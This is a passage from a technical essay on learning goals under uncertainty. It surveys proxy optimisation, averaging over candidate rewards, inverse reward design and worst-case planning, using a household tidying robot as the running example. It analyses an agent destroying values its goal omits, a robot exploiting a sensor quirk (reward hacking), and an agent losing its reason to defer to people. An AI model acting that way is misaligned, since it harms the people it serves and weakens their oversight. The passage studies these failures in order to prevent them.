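Potential shaping can turn a small error in the assumed discount factor into a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the owner's is really 0.98. The robot cannot rule out a shaping term that cancels out at 0.99, but at 0.98 that term leaves 0.01 × Φ(next state) at every step. The potential Φ has no upper limit. If Φ is 10,000 for any state in which the post is under the sofa, the inferred reward function includes 100 spurious points for every step the post stays there.

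These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. A learner that favours small or simple reward functions would have no reason to pick an enormous Φ. Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can go with an almost complete reversal of the reward function, but this is less alarming for noisy rationality because the reversed preferences can be weak. Someone who leaves a lamp on 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference from someone who leaves it on 49.9% of the time, and their scale counts that as a total error even though neither person cares much about the lamp.

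A more detailed model of human error can help if it is right. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates users who forget or misremember what they have seen and then act sensibly on the resulting false beliefs. Each simulated user has to memorise an object and walk to the matching arm of a T-shaped maze. From fewer than 100 observed steps, the method can recover how limited the user's memory is. However, the method is given the rules of the maze and the form of the forgetting, so it only has to estimate a rate. With real people, the assumed form could be wrong.

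### Features missing from the goal

An agent could understand human error perfectly and still lack a concept for something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case. It describes the world by L attributes, and people want more of each. The proxy reward increases with some attributes and leaves out the rest. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value.

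If optimising such a proxy leads to a stable final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could get a higher score by lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The true reward is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and quality. Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero, and that the system starts with 3 each for revenue and quality and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and quality, the total can rise to its maximum of 20, where all four equal 5. Shifting more resources continues to raise the proxy until revenue and quality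 are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which lowers the total to about 14.1.

The main theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level u, the possible states with a true reward of at least u must form a compact set when the attributes' minimums are ignored. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the state either impossible or worse than u. If this condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the true reward down to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, this is not guaranteed for at least one incomplete proxy.

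Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. Suppose the true reward is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, but the proxy counts only x. Neither feature can go below zero, and the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If both features start at 3, the true reward falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. The condition is too weak because it holds in both cases, although optimising the proxy does harm only in the first. It is too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though incomplete proxies can still do harm in such a world.

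Neth proposes another condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. If this holds, an agent that reaches a stable optimum of the proxy leaves people worse off than they were at the start. The condition needs only a ranking of states, without numerical values. Neth adds that the same results hold if each feature is an expected value, so they also cover an agent that is unsure of the outcomes of its actions.

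Actual Balance is easier to apply to a particular case. The owner's late father's desk, which is missing from both of the robot's candidate goals, probably satisfies it, because no amount of tidiness would make up for losing the desk, while the order of the cutlery drawer probably doesn't. Neither Neth nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how soon the harm begins, since their theorems only describe the end result of optimisation.

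Both arguments also depend on the resource constraint, because they assume that lowering any attribute frees something the agent can use to raise another. This is plausible for the desk, which takes up space, but it isn't true of everything. For example, a robot rewarded for cleaning the attic and bedroom gains nothing by making the kitchen dirty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an agent can optimise an incomplete proxy safely if it keeps all the omitted attributes constant. Neth objects that this may require measuring those attributes, and people often use a proxy because they can't measure them. Uncertainty among the candidate goals doesn't help if every candidate omits the same feature, because an average of their reward functions omits it too.

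### When no candidate is right

Skalse and Abate assume in their guarantees that the true reward is among the candidates. They suggest that a smaller set of candidates might exclude the pairs of reward functions that cause the worst errors, but add that the set would still have to contain the true reward. If it doesn't, the posterior won't show that the true reward is missing. With enough evidence, the posterior typically settles on the candidate that best predicts behaviour, even if that candidate is far from what the person wants.

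The owner never moves anything on her father's desk, out of respect for it. The easy-to-find goal also predicts that she will leave things in their usual places, so the robot treats every day the desk stays untouched as evidence for that goal. Because that goal favours emptying the desk into labelled drawers, the robot becomes more willing to disturb the desk as it grows more confident in the goal.

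Extending the list of candidates to every reward function doesn't solve the problem if the agent is also unsure how people turn goals into actions, because the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe returns. No observation of the owner's behaviour can then rule out the hypothesis that she wants the opposite of what her actions suggest. A designer has to decide in advance which goals and human errors are plausible, and behaviour alone can't show whether that decision was right.

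*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes a more radical objection. It follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in arguing that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If so, no single reward function expresses what people want, and no list of reward functions contains a correct one. Even the assumption that people have a reward function would then be a value judgement. Philosophers dispute Berlin's view, and even if it is right, some reward functions may be much better approximations than others. The objection does show that a list could lack the true reward even if its designer was careful.

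### Values, target and estimate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, distinguishes between what an agent's owner actually wants, the target the agent is told to learn, and the agent's current estimate of that target. The target might be whichever listed reward function best explains the owner's behaviour, assuming she is noisily rational. More evidence brings the estimate closer to the target, but it doesn't bring the target closer to what she wants, because the agent's design treats the target as correct by definition.

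Even if a designer tells the robot to treat its goal as an estimate of what the owner really wants, the robot still needs a rule for what counts as evidence of those wants and how much weight to give it. That rule defines a new target, which can also be wrong.

Early in learning, an agent's uncertainty about its goal can make up for errors in the goal it has inferred. Suppose the owner wants clear surfaces but forgets her glasses on four evenings in ten. After ten evenings, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal. If she then complains about the clutter, and the robot considers this complaint 20 times as likely under the clear-surfaces goal, the odds move to 2 to 1 in favour of the right goal. After fifty evenings, the odds are about 100,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal. The same complaint only reduces them to 5,000 to 1, which still strongly favours the wrong goal. This is the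 root of the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent that has finished learning has no further reason to defer to people.

The distinction also matters for an agent that avoids plans it is unsure about. Like the Bayesian correction to scores, this caution does not rule out flawed plans that the agent is confident about.

Whether a search will choose one of these plans depends on how many plans it considers and how large the errors are. Suppose one plan in a million has a flaw the agent doesn't suspect, and the scores of all other plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows how often the highest-scoring plan is flawed when every flawed plan scores 4 and when every flawed plan scores 10.

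| Plans searched | Flawed plans score 4 | Flawed plans score 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | under 0.01% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

A flawed plan that scores 4 almost never wins, because any search large enough to find it usually also finds a sound plan with a higher score. A flawed plan that scores 10, however, wins almost every time the search finds it. The argument therefore requires both a large search and confident errors that are large compared with the best scores sound plans can reach.

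That condition may be easier to meet than the table suggests. The score of a sound plan is often limited, because once the flat is tidy there is little left to gain by honest means. Even a modest flaw can then produce the highest score. Most planners also look for improvements on plans that already score well, rather than sampling at random as the table assumes, and this can lead them to a flaw much sooner.

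A flawed plan that the agent chooses is most dangerous when it scores well because it takes resources from something the goal model leaves out, as when the robot gets rid of the desk to make space.

Caution still helps if the agent's uncertainty leads it to reject most flawed plans. If it rejects 99 of every 100, a random search must be 100 times larger to have the same chance of finding a flawed plan that the agent accepts. That could be enough protection for a robot whose planning ability stays fixed, but the protection weakens as the planner improves.

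## What averaging over possible goals does and does not prevent

An agent with several candidate goals can score each plan by its probability-weighted average return. Such an agent does not generally act more carefully when it is less sure of the goal.

### One goal made from many

Let pᵢ be the probability of candidate Rᵢ, and let sₜ be the state at step t. The average score of a plan is

Σᵢ pᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ R̄(sₜ)], where R̄(s) = Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(s)

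Averaging a plan's expected return over the possible reward functions gives the same result as computing its expected return under the mean reward R̄, because both calculations add the same terms in a different order. R̄ is an ordinary reward function, so the agent ranks plans exactly as it would if it were certain that R̄ was the true reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent planning this way ignores the uncertainty it has computed. A robot that thinks folding the laundry is worth either 20 points or nothing, with equal probability, will make the same choices as one that is certain it is worth 10.

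The result requires the posterior to stay fixed. An agent that expects to learn more can plan to act differently depending on what it learns, which may give it a reason to ask a question first. The result also assumes that the agent's beliefs about the goal are independent of its beliefs about how the world works. Without independence, each possible world has its own mean reward, but the agent still doesn't value a plan less because it is unsure about the goal.

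*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the same fact in terms of regret. The policy that is best for the mean reward also has the lowest average regret over the posterior. The best possible return under each candidate reward doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any increase in average return lowers average regret by the same amount.

An agent that averages over possible goals can do much better than one that adopts the most likely goal. Suppose the clear-surfaces goal and the easy-to-find goal are equally likely. Closed boxes score 100 under the first and 0 under the second, a labelled heap on the table scores the reverse, and open shelves score 60 under both. An agent that commits to one goal gets 50 on average, while an agent that averages chooses the shelves and gets 60. But the averaging agent hedges only when that gives the highest average score, so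 if the shelves scored 49, it would gamble on the boxes or the heap, which each average 50.

*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the objection that the mean's optimal policy may be inconsistent with the behaviour the agent learned from. The open shelves are an example, since an owner with either goal would never choose them for herself. This is a drawback for explaining her behaviour, but it matters less for a robot acting on her behalf, because the shelves are a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which goal she has.

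### Errors that cancel

Knowing that a proxy may be wrong doesn't by itself change what an averaging agent does. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *All I know is Goodhart*, writes the true reward U as the proxy V plus an unknown error W. Suppose the agent considers every possible error exactly as likely as its opposite, so that W and −W have the same probability. The errors then average zero for every plan, and

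expected U(plan) = V(plan) + expected W(plan) = V(plan)

The agent maximises the proxy unchanged. This is true even if it believes that the errors are a thousand times larger than the proxy.

Armstrong doesn't think real uncertainty about goals is symmetric. In his example, the owners of a factory want nails, but the proxy counts straight pieces of metal. The proxy's error is the number of nails minus the number of pieces. Reversing the sign of this error gives a candidate goal equal to twice the number of pieces, minus the number of nails. Nobody would want that, so a sensible agent should give that goal a much lower probability.

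He then adds one piece of knowledge, that maximising the proxy leaves people worse off than some default policy would. Writing U as V + W and rearranging gives

W(default) − W(proxy-maximising) > V(proxy-maximising) − V(default)

If the default policy has a proxy score of 10 and the proxy-maximising policy has 100, the proxy-maximising policy is worse under the true goal only if the proxy's error favours the default by more than 90 points. An agent that knows the error is this large ranks the proxy-maximising policy below the default. A more capable agent can reach a higher proxy score, which would take a larger error to offset, so knowing that its proxy-maximising policy is worse than the default rules out more candidate goals.

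A reader of the post objected that the agent could find another policy. If a different policy has a proxy score of 99 and its errors are unrelated to the first policy's, the new knowledge leaves its score at 99. Armstrong accepts that the agent would need further information to reach a good goal. The agent has to know something about the structure of the errors, such as which features of a plan make a high score suspicious.

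### What a correct posterior guarantees

Averaging has a strong argument in its favour. Call a posterior correct if, among all the cases in which the agent would see the same evidence, each candidate is the true reward exactly as often as the posterior says. The average score of a plan is then its average true value across those cases. This has two consequences:

- The chosen plan does as well on average as the agent predicted, for the same reason that Smith and Winkler's correction removes the optimizer's curse.
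- No other rule does better on average without new information. Given the same evidence, another rule must pick some plan from the same list, and no plan on the list has a higher average true value than the one with the highest score. Picking at random doesn't help, because it only mixes plans that are no better. Since this holds for every possible body of evidence, it also holds on average over all of them.

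*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the value people would get with no agent deployed as a baseline and calls anything below it detrimental. If the agent can leave everything alone, and doing so has the same value as having no agent, then an averaging agent with a correct posterior never falls below that baseline on average, though it can still do great harm in a particular case.

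*AISC team report* (2023), by participants in the research programme AI Safety Camp, also concludes that an agent with an ideal distribution over goals would anticipate any tendency of its proxy to overrate plans. But the team doubts that a real agent could have such a distribution. Priors are hard to specify, exact computation may be impossible, and the agent relies most on its prior for the highest-scoring actions, where designers usually have little data.

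In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski argues that a weighted mixture of slightly wrong goals is itself a slightly wrong goal. The mixture may be closer to the truth than any of its parts, and so withstand a harder search, but Demski sees no reason for it to withstand an unlimited one. A designer might reply that the robot's probabilities express our uncertainty as well as we can manage, so any other choice would be irrational. According to Demski, this defense would work if the probabilities were objectively right or exactly matched the designer's own beliefs. A prior programmed into a machine is unlikely to meet either condition.

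The agent can partly make up for a wrong prior by comparing its past scores with how the plans turned out. If plans it scored at 50 were usually worth 30, it can lower such scores in future. Demski thinks this calibration deals with much of the ordinary optimizer's curse. It offers little protection against extreme plans, because the agent has rarely or never seen how one turned out.

Marklund and colleagues treat the prior used in the average as the designer's initial uncertainty, whereas many papers treat it as the agent's. The designer is uncertain partly because they have not had time to work out a full description of their own preferences. On this reading, the guarantee holds for the designer only if the agent's probabilities match those the designer would have after seeing the same evidence, and an agent can follow every rule of probability without meeting this condition.

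### A plan that no listed goal warns against

Suppose the tidying robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the clear-surfaces goal (A) and 0.4 to the easy-to-find goal (B). The true goal (C) is that nobody touches the desk of the owner's late father. The robot has never considered C, so C has a probability of zero.

| Plan | Under A | Under B | Robot's average | Under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: pack everything loose into sealed boxes | 100 | −120 | 12 | 0 |
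| Y: wash the cups and shelve the books | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Z: replace the desk with labelled drawers | 50 | 50 | 50 | −1,000 |

If only X and Y are available, the robot chooses X, because X's expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12 and Y's is 10. It chooses X even though it estimates a 40% chance of making the owner much worse off. This would not be a mistake if A or B were true and the probabilities were right. Over ten separate choices like this one, X would bring 120 points on average and Y would bring 100. Someone who finds X reckless may actually disagree with the figures. If the loss under B were 126 instead of 120, the robot would choose Y.

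Once Z is available, the robot chooses it because 50 is the highest average. A robot that planned for the worst listed goal would also choose Z, since no other plan scores as high as 50 under both goals. A and B give Z the same score, so checking for disagreement between them would not flag it. The robot predicted a gain of 50 points, but the owner loses her father's desk, which counts as minus 1,000.

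Averaging would have protected the desk if C had been on the list with enough probability. If C took its share from A and B in proportion, the robot would give up Z once C's probability reached about 3.7%. At 1%, Z would still score 39.5 and win easily. The probability needed depends on how bad the plan is under the true goal and how good it looks under the others.

More generally, as Demski points out, a goal's probability sets the rate at which the agent will trade that goal against the others, rather than reserving a share of the agent's effort for it. Suppose every candidate goal scores plans from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the true goal has probability p. A plan that scores 0 under the true goal can have an average score of up to 1 − p, if it scores 1 under all the others. A plan that scores 1 under the true goal has an average score of at least p. So p must be above one half for us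 to be sure that the agent won't choose a plan that scores 0 under the true goal.

This is a worst case, and Demski expects the usual case to be better. Candidates with high probability all fit the same evidence about people, so they tend to overlap with the true goal, and a plan that is terrible under the true goal will often score poorly under some of them too. But this helps only where the candidates agree with the true goal. A and B probably agree with the owner about dirty cups, but that doesn't protect the desk.

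### Diminishing returns

Whether averaging leads to extreme plans also depends on the shape of the candidate reward functions. Armstrong shows this with an example in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018). An agent knows of 5 variables that people care about. People also care about 100 of another 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which. It has a budget of 1,000 to divide among all of them, and investing x in a variable raises it from zero to √x, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

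If the agent considers only the 5 known variables, it invests 200 in each, which raises each to about 14 and gives people a total value of about 71. If it instead averages over all the possibilities, it gives each of the 1,000 unknown variables a one in ten chance of mattering. Its best plan is then to invest about 67 in each known variable and 0.67 in each unknown one. Two thirds of the budget goes to variables that may not matter, and the expected total rises to about 122.

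If returns were linear, so that investing x raised a variable by x, the agent would invest nothing in the unknown variables, because a unit invested in a known variable would always be worth 1 and a unit invested in an unknown one only 0.1 on average. The agent's uncertainty and its rule for choosing are the same as in the version with diminishing returns, so it spreads its effort in that version only because returns diminish.

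In a dispute over Demski's one-half condition, Armstrong argued that the true goal can lose everything only if its value is roughly linear in resources. Diminishing returns prevent a total loss, but they can still leave the true goal with little. If two goals with square-root returns compete for the same resources and the true one has a probability of 0.1, it gets about 1.2% of the resources and about 11% of its maximum value.

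The agent may also neglect a likely goal in favour of one that is easier to satisfy. Suppose that one goal has a probability of 0.7 and gives 1 point for each hour of work, while another has a probability of 0.3 and gives 10. The agent will spend all its time on the less likely goal, because an hour spent on it is worth 3 points on average, compared with 0.7 for the more likely one. A long list of candidate goals will probably include some that are very easy to satisfy, and the agent will pursue these unless their probabilities are low enough to compensate.

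Armstrong's example shows the opposite side of this problem. He makes some of the unknown variables "stiff", or far harder to raise. The averaging agent leaves these barely above zero, even though they are just as likely to matter as the other unknown variables. He then changes the reward so that the outcome is only as good as the lowest variable people care about, while the agent still averages over which variables those are. With only a few stiff variables, the agent mostly ignores them despite the chance that one matters. With 40, the chance that at least one matters is almost 99%, and the agent raises every variable to the same level. Its caution comes entirely from the belief that losing any one important thing would ruin the outcome.

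These results assume that the designer can list all the relevant variables and that the agent knows whether people want each one to be high or low. Armstrong acknowledges that either assumption may fail. If the agent doesn't know which direction people prefer, the shape of the reward matters again. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether the owner would like the flat warmer or cooler. If a five-degree change gains 10 points in the right direction and loses 10 in the wrong one, the average is zero, and the robot may let the temperature drift to any extreme as a side effect of some other plan. If the right direction gains only 3 points and the wrong one still loses 10, the change loses 3.5 points on average, so the robot has a reason to leave the thermostat alone.

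In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong sorts variables into groups. Some are good to have more of, some are necessary for anything else to have value, and some are disastrous if they become negative. He finds that an averaging agent can be fairly wrong about how many variables in a group matter without doing much harm. Putting a variable in the wrong group is far more dangerous. If the desk is necessary to the owner's happiness at home, but the robot lists it as a pleasant object worth 20 points, the robot will trade it for drawers worth 50.

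### Putting goals on a common scale

So far we have assumed that a point under one goal is worth the same as a point under another, but behaviour doesn't establish this. As Neth notes, decision theory normally fixes a utility function only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. Adding a constant to the scores under one goal doesn't affect which plan has the highest average, since every plan's score changes by the same amount, though it can matter to a worst-case rule. Multiplying the scores can change the choice. If all the scores under B were just 4% larger, the robot would choose Y instead of X.

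A behavioural model often sets the scale of rewards by assumption. Under noisy rationality, a person's choices depend only on the product of β and the reward. Suppose two people share the flat and care equally about how it looks, but one is more forgetful and has half the other's β. If the robot assumes that both have the same β, it will infer rewards half as large for the forgetful person. Adding the two people's rewards then gives that person half as much influence only because they are more forgetful.

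A designer can instead rescale each goal, for example so that the best available plan scores 1 and the worst scores 0. With only X and Y available, X scores 0.6 and Y scores 0.4, so the more probable goal decides. Suppose the robot could also tip the kitchen bin over the furniture, which scores −1,000 under A and −150 under B. This third plan stretches A's scale much more than B's, so the difference between X and Y under A becomes small. Y now wins by 0.95 to 0.68, which means that adding a plan no robot would choose has reversed the choice between X and Y.

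In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) found the same effect in trained agents. They used small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it toward one. The agent divided its belief between a utilitarian theory, which counts all harms, and a deontological theory, which counts mainly the harms the agent causes. One of their methods rescales each theory's scores by their variance. They then added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never took this action, but in many situations it stopped diverting the trolley. The new action had increased the variance of the utilitarian scores more than that of the deontological scores, which reduced the weight of the utilitarian case for diverting the trolley.

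The other method gives each theory an equal budget of votes to spend on actions and weights the votes by the agent's belief in the theory. The doomsday action had no effect on this method, but when the agent faced a single trolley problem, the more probable theory always won, however many lives were at stake. In a version with a compromise action, the agent essentially never chose the compromise.

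Some fault of this kind is unavoidable because of Arrow's theorem, a result about voting. Suppose a deterministic rule never chooses an option when every theory prefers another, and its choice between two options never changes because a third is added. The theorem implies that such a rule must let a single theory decide everything. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that designers could instead learn a common scale from people, by asking them to score outcomes directly or to say what an agent should do when it is unsure which theory is right. The answers would be further evidence about human values, and the agent would need correct assumptions to interpret them.

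## Planning for the worst plausible goal

An agent can also judge each plan by its lowest score under any of the agent's candidate goals. It then rejects a plan that scores very badly under one plausible goal, even if the plan scores well under all the others. This only helps if the harmful plan scores badly under at least one candidate, so the agent's uncertainty has to include such a goal. Inverse reward design is a method for producing that kind of uncertainty from a reward function that someone has written.

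### Reading a written reward as evidence

People who write a reward function usually test it in a few environments and adjust it until the behaviour looks right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the resulting function is good evidence of what the designer wants in those environments, but weak evidence of what the designer wants elsewhere. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She tests her reward function on maps of dirt and grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the function gives it an arbitrary value.

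The reward for a trajectory is w · φ, where φ lists features of the trajectory, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and w lists the weight of each feature. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that Alice's written reward produces in the training environment. The method assumes that she is noisily rational about writing rewards:

P(written reward | true weights w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

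So Alice is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in training is good under the true weights. Here β sets how good she is at the job. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Suppose the direct route on the training map crosses four cells of grass, a detour over dirt is three steps longer, and every step subtracts 1 point. Alice can either penalise grass, which makes the robot take the detour, or ignore it, which sends the robot straight across. If each grass cell really subtracts 2 extra points, the detour is better by 5 points, and with β = 1 she writes the penalty 99% of the time. If grass subtracts nothing extra, the direct route is better by 3 points, and she writes the penalty only 5% of the time. A robot that thought these two possibilities equally likely would become about 95% sure that grass matters after seeing the penalty.

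The first possibility has two versions, one in which a lava cell subtracts 100 points and one in which it subtracts nothing. The training map has no lava, so both versions predict Alice's choice equally well. The robot's probabilities for the true value of lava therefore stay the same as in its prior, whatever value her reward function gives lava.

The normalising constant Z(w) adds up exp(β w · φ) for the behaviour produced by every reward function Alice could have written. Without it, the method would favour any weights that give high scores to everything. Calculating it takes a lot of computation, because each alternative reward requires solving a planning problem, and there may be infinitely many alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a limited sample of alternative rewards and solves the planning problem only for those. The other sums over possible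 trajectories instead of possible rewards, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out what Alice's reward would make it do in training, then treats this behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times.

### Two ways to take the minimum

Once the robot has a sample of weights w₁, w₂ and so on from the posterior, it can choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

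best plan = argmax over trajectories of minᵢ wᵢ · φ(trajectory)

A stricter version takes the minimum separately at each step:

best plan = argmax over trajectories of Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ)

Suppose a route crosses one cell each of two unfamiliar terrains. One sampled reward assigns them −10 and +12, and another assigns them +12 and −10. Both give the route a total of +2, so the whole-trajectory rule scores it at +2. The per-step rule scores it at −20, although no sampled reward makes both terrains negative.

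The per-step rule did substantially better in tests, although it looks overly cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the reason is that a small sample represents the posterior poorly. The per-step rule needs at least one sample that rates each dangerous terrain badly, but it can be a different sample for each terrain. The whole-trajectory rule needs a single sample that rates all of them badly. Suppose there are three such terrains, and each sample has an independent 10% chance of rating any one of them badly. With 50 samples, the per-step rule has a bad rating for every terrain about 98% of the time, while the whole-trajectory rule has a sample that rates all three badly about 5% of the time.

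The sample size therefore implicitly affects how cautious the agent is. If a group of goals has a total probability of 5%, a sample of ten goals will miss the whole group about 60% of the time, and a sample of a hundred will miss it less than 1% of the time.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot that planned cautiously with one that took the written reward literally, measuring the share of runs in which each entered at least one lava cell.

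In the two simpler versions, the robot had a ready-made indicator for each kind of terrain. One version tested for side effects. Its written reward included an untested weight on lava, and a robot that followed the reward literally might drive straight through. The other version modelled reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot whose written reward relied on the first sensor could head for the lava to collect the reward. The posterior gave equal probability to a reward that relied on the second sensor, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

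In the two harder versions, each terrain produced its own distribution of 50-dimensional observations, with no indicator for lava. The designer built the written reward from examples of dirt, grass and target only. In one version, a linear regression on 1,000 examples predicted reward directly from the observations. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label.

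The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one in all four versions, though the paper shows the shares only as bars, without figures. Results with raw observations were close to those in the simpler versions, but every method did worse with the classifier. A classifier that has never seen lava must label it dirt, grass or target, and one cell labelled as a target is enough to attract the robot. If each of ten lava cells had a 10% chance of getting that label, at least one would get it 65% of the time. Inference also became harder because the cautious robot searched for a reward that was linear in the raw observations, while the behaviour it had to explain came from a plan based on labels, which are not a linear function of those observations.

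These conditions favour the method. The experimenters generated the written rewards themselves, by random choice in the simpler versions, so no human designer made a systematic mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method can be expected to work only if the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would come close. Similarly, the tidying robot could distrust its reward for moving an heirloom if it had a feature that distinguished heirlooms from other furniture and knew that its training flats contained none. If it sees the desk only as a table, every candidate reward will treat the desk like any other table.

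### Where to put zero

A worst-case rule compares scores across reward functions, so, unlike averaging, it depends on where each function's zero point is set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two actions. Shifting the features so that the second action has a value of zero for every feature makes it score zero under every candidate reward function. Any candidate that scores the second action higher than the first then gives the first a negative score, so a cautious agent will choose the second unless every candidate scores the first higher. Shifting the features to put the first action at zero favours the first action in the same way.

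| | Score under R₁ | Score under R₂ | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Second action | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| First action, with the second set to zero | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second action, with the second set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious choice differs between the two halves of the table, even though the agent has the same beliefs in both about which action is better and by how much. The first action leads by one point on average in both halves.

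Evidence about people doesn't determine where the zero of a reward function lies, because models of noisy rationality depend only on differences in reward, which stay the same when a constant is added. In an interview with Filan, host of a podcast on AI risk, Dylan Hadfield-Menell recalled that his first attempt at cautious planning "totally failed" for this reason. The sampling procedure let these constants drift at random, and they affected the minimum across the sampled rewards more than the actual values did. The fix was to choose a reference point on which all the sampled rewards had to agree. That choice also determines what the robot does when it is very unsure, and Hadfield-Menell said "you have to say what to do in that case".

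The team compared three reference points:

- **The starting state.** Every candidate gives the initial state a value of zero, so a very uncertain robot stays where it is. This suits a robot in a hallway better than a car in moving traffic.
- **Behaviour in training.** The average features from the training environment get a value of zero, and an uncertain robot tries to reproduce what it did there.
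- **The other available trajectories.** The robot subtracts log Σ exp(w · φ) over all trajectories from each score. The result is the log of the probability that a noisily rational agent with those weights would take this trajectory. A plan does well if it compares favourably with the alternatives under every candidate.

Training behaviour worked best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the maps, since the robot could usually find a route much like those it had taken in training. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation. If a new environment offers nothing similar, an instruction to act as in training gives the robot little guidance.

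### Averaging over the worst few per cent

Under a strict minimum, one very unlikely reward function can rule out a plan. A softer rule, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages a plan's scores over the worst few per cent of the posterior. Suppose there are 100 equally likely reward functions, and a plan scores 10 under 96 of them and −20, −40, −60 and −80 under the other four. Its average score is 7.6 and its worst is −80. Its CVaR at the 5% level is the mean of its five lowest scores, (−80 − 60 − 40 − 20 + 10) / 5 = −38.

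The similarly named value at risk is the score at the edge of the worst 5%, which is 10 here. It gives no sign of the four bad outcomes beyond that edge. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is also computationally intractable in general, whereas CVaR has a convenient form:

CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − E[max(0, σ − score)] / q ]

Here q is the share of the posterior that counts as the worst, 0.05 in the example. Setting σ = 10 gives 10 − 2.4/0.05 = −38, as before.

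Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use this form to turn cautious planning into a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. Their agent maximises

λ × average score + (1 − λ) × CVaR

With λ = 1, the method averages over goals, and with λ = 0 it uses only the worst cases. The score can be the policy's return, or the policy's return minus the demonstrator's. Subtracting the demonstrator's return removes the problem of where to set each goal's zero point, because a constant added to a candidate goal's scores changes both returns equally and cancels.

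Their first experiment modeled a factory machine that ages through four states. Replacing its parts is expensive, and the cost of leaving it alone is usually low but occasionally very high. They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior over these costs and used the worst 1%. The averaging agent never replaced anything. The fully cautious agent always replaced parts in the last state and sometimes replaced them in the two states before it. Intermediate settings gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the worst cases.

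A cautious agent might replace parts "some of the time" because it can gain by choosing at random, which an averaging agent never can. In the earlier example, closed boxes scored 100 and 0 under the robot's two goals, and a labelled heap scored 0 and 100. A coin toss between them has an expected score of 50 under either goal, so its worst-case expected score is 50, compared with 0 for the boxes or the heap alone. The owner still ends up with either the boxes or the heap, each of which scores 0 under one of the goals.

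In the second experiment, a person crossed a grid of white and red cells and kept to the white ones. The agent had to choose a route out of a corner the person never visited, where the shortest route led through red. The averaging agent took the shortest route. An agent that was fully cautious about doing worse than the demonstrator avoided red altogether. An agent that was fully cautious about its total return crossed one red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and the longer route used more of them. Both cautious agents had the same posterior and planned for the worst 5% of cases, so their routes differed only because one measured its return against the demonstrator's and the other did not.

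Brown and colleagues found that their method beat both an older max-min method and one that ignores risk. But they judged all the policies by the agent's own posterior, so the result shows that the optimisation works but not whether the posterior is right. They acknowledge that the method does not guarantee safety.

### More recent versions

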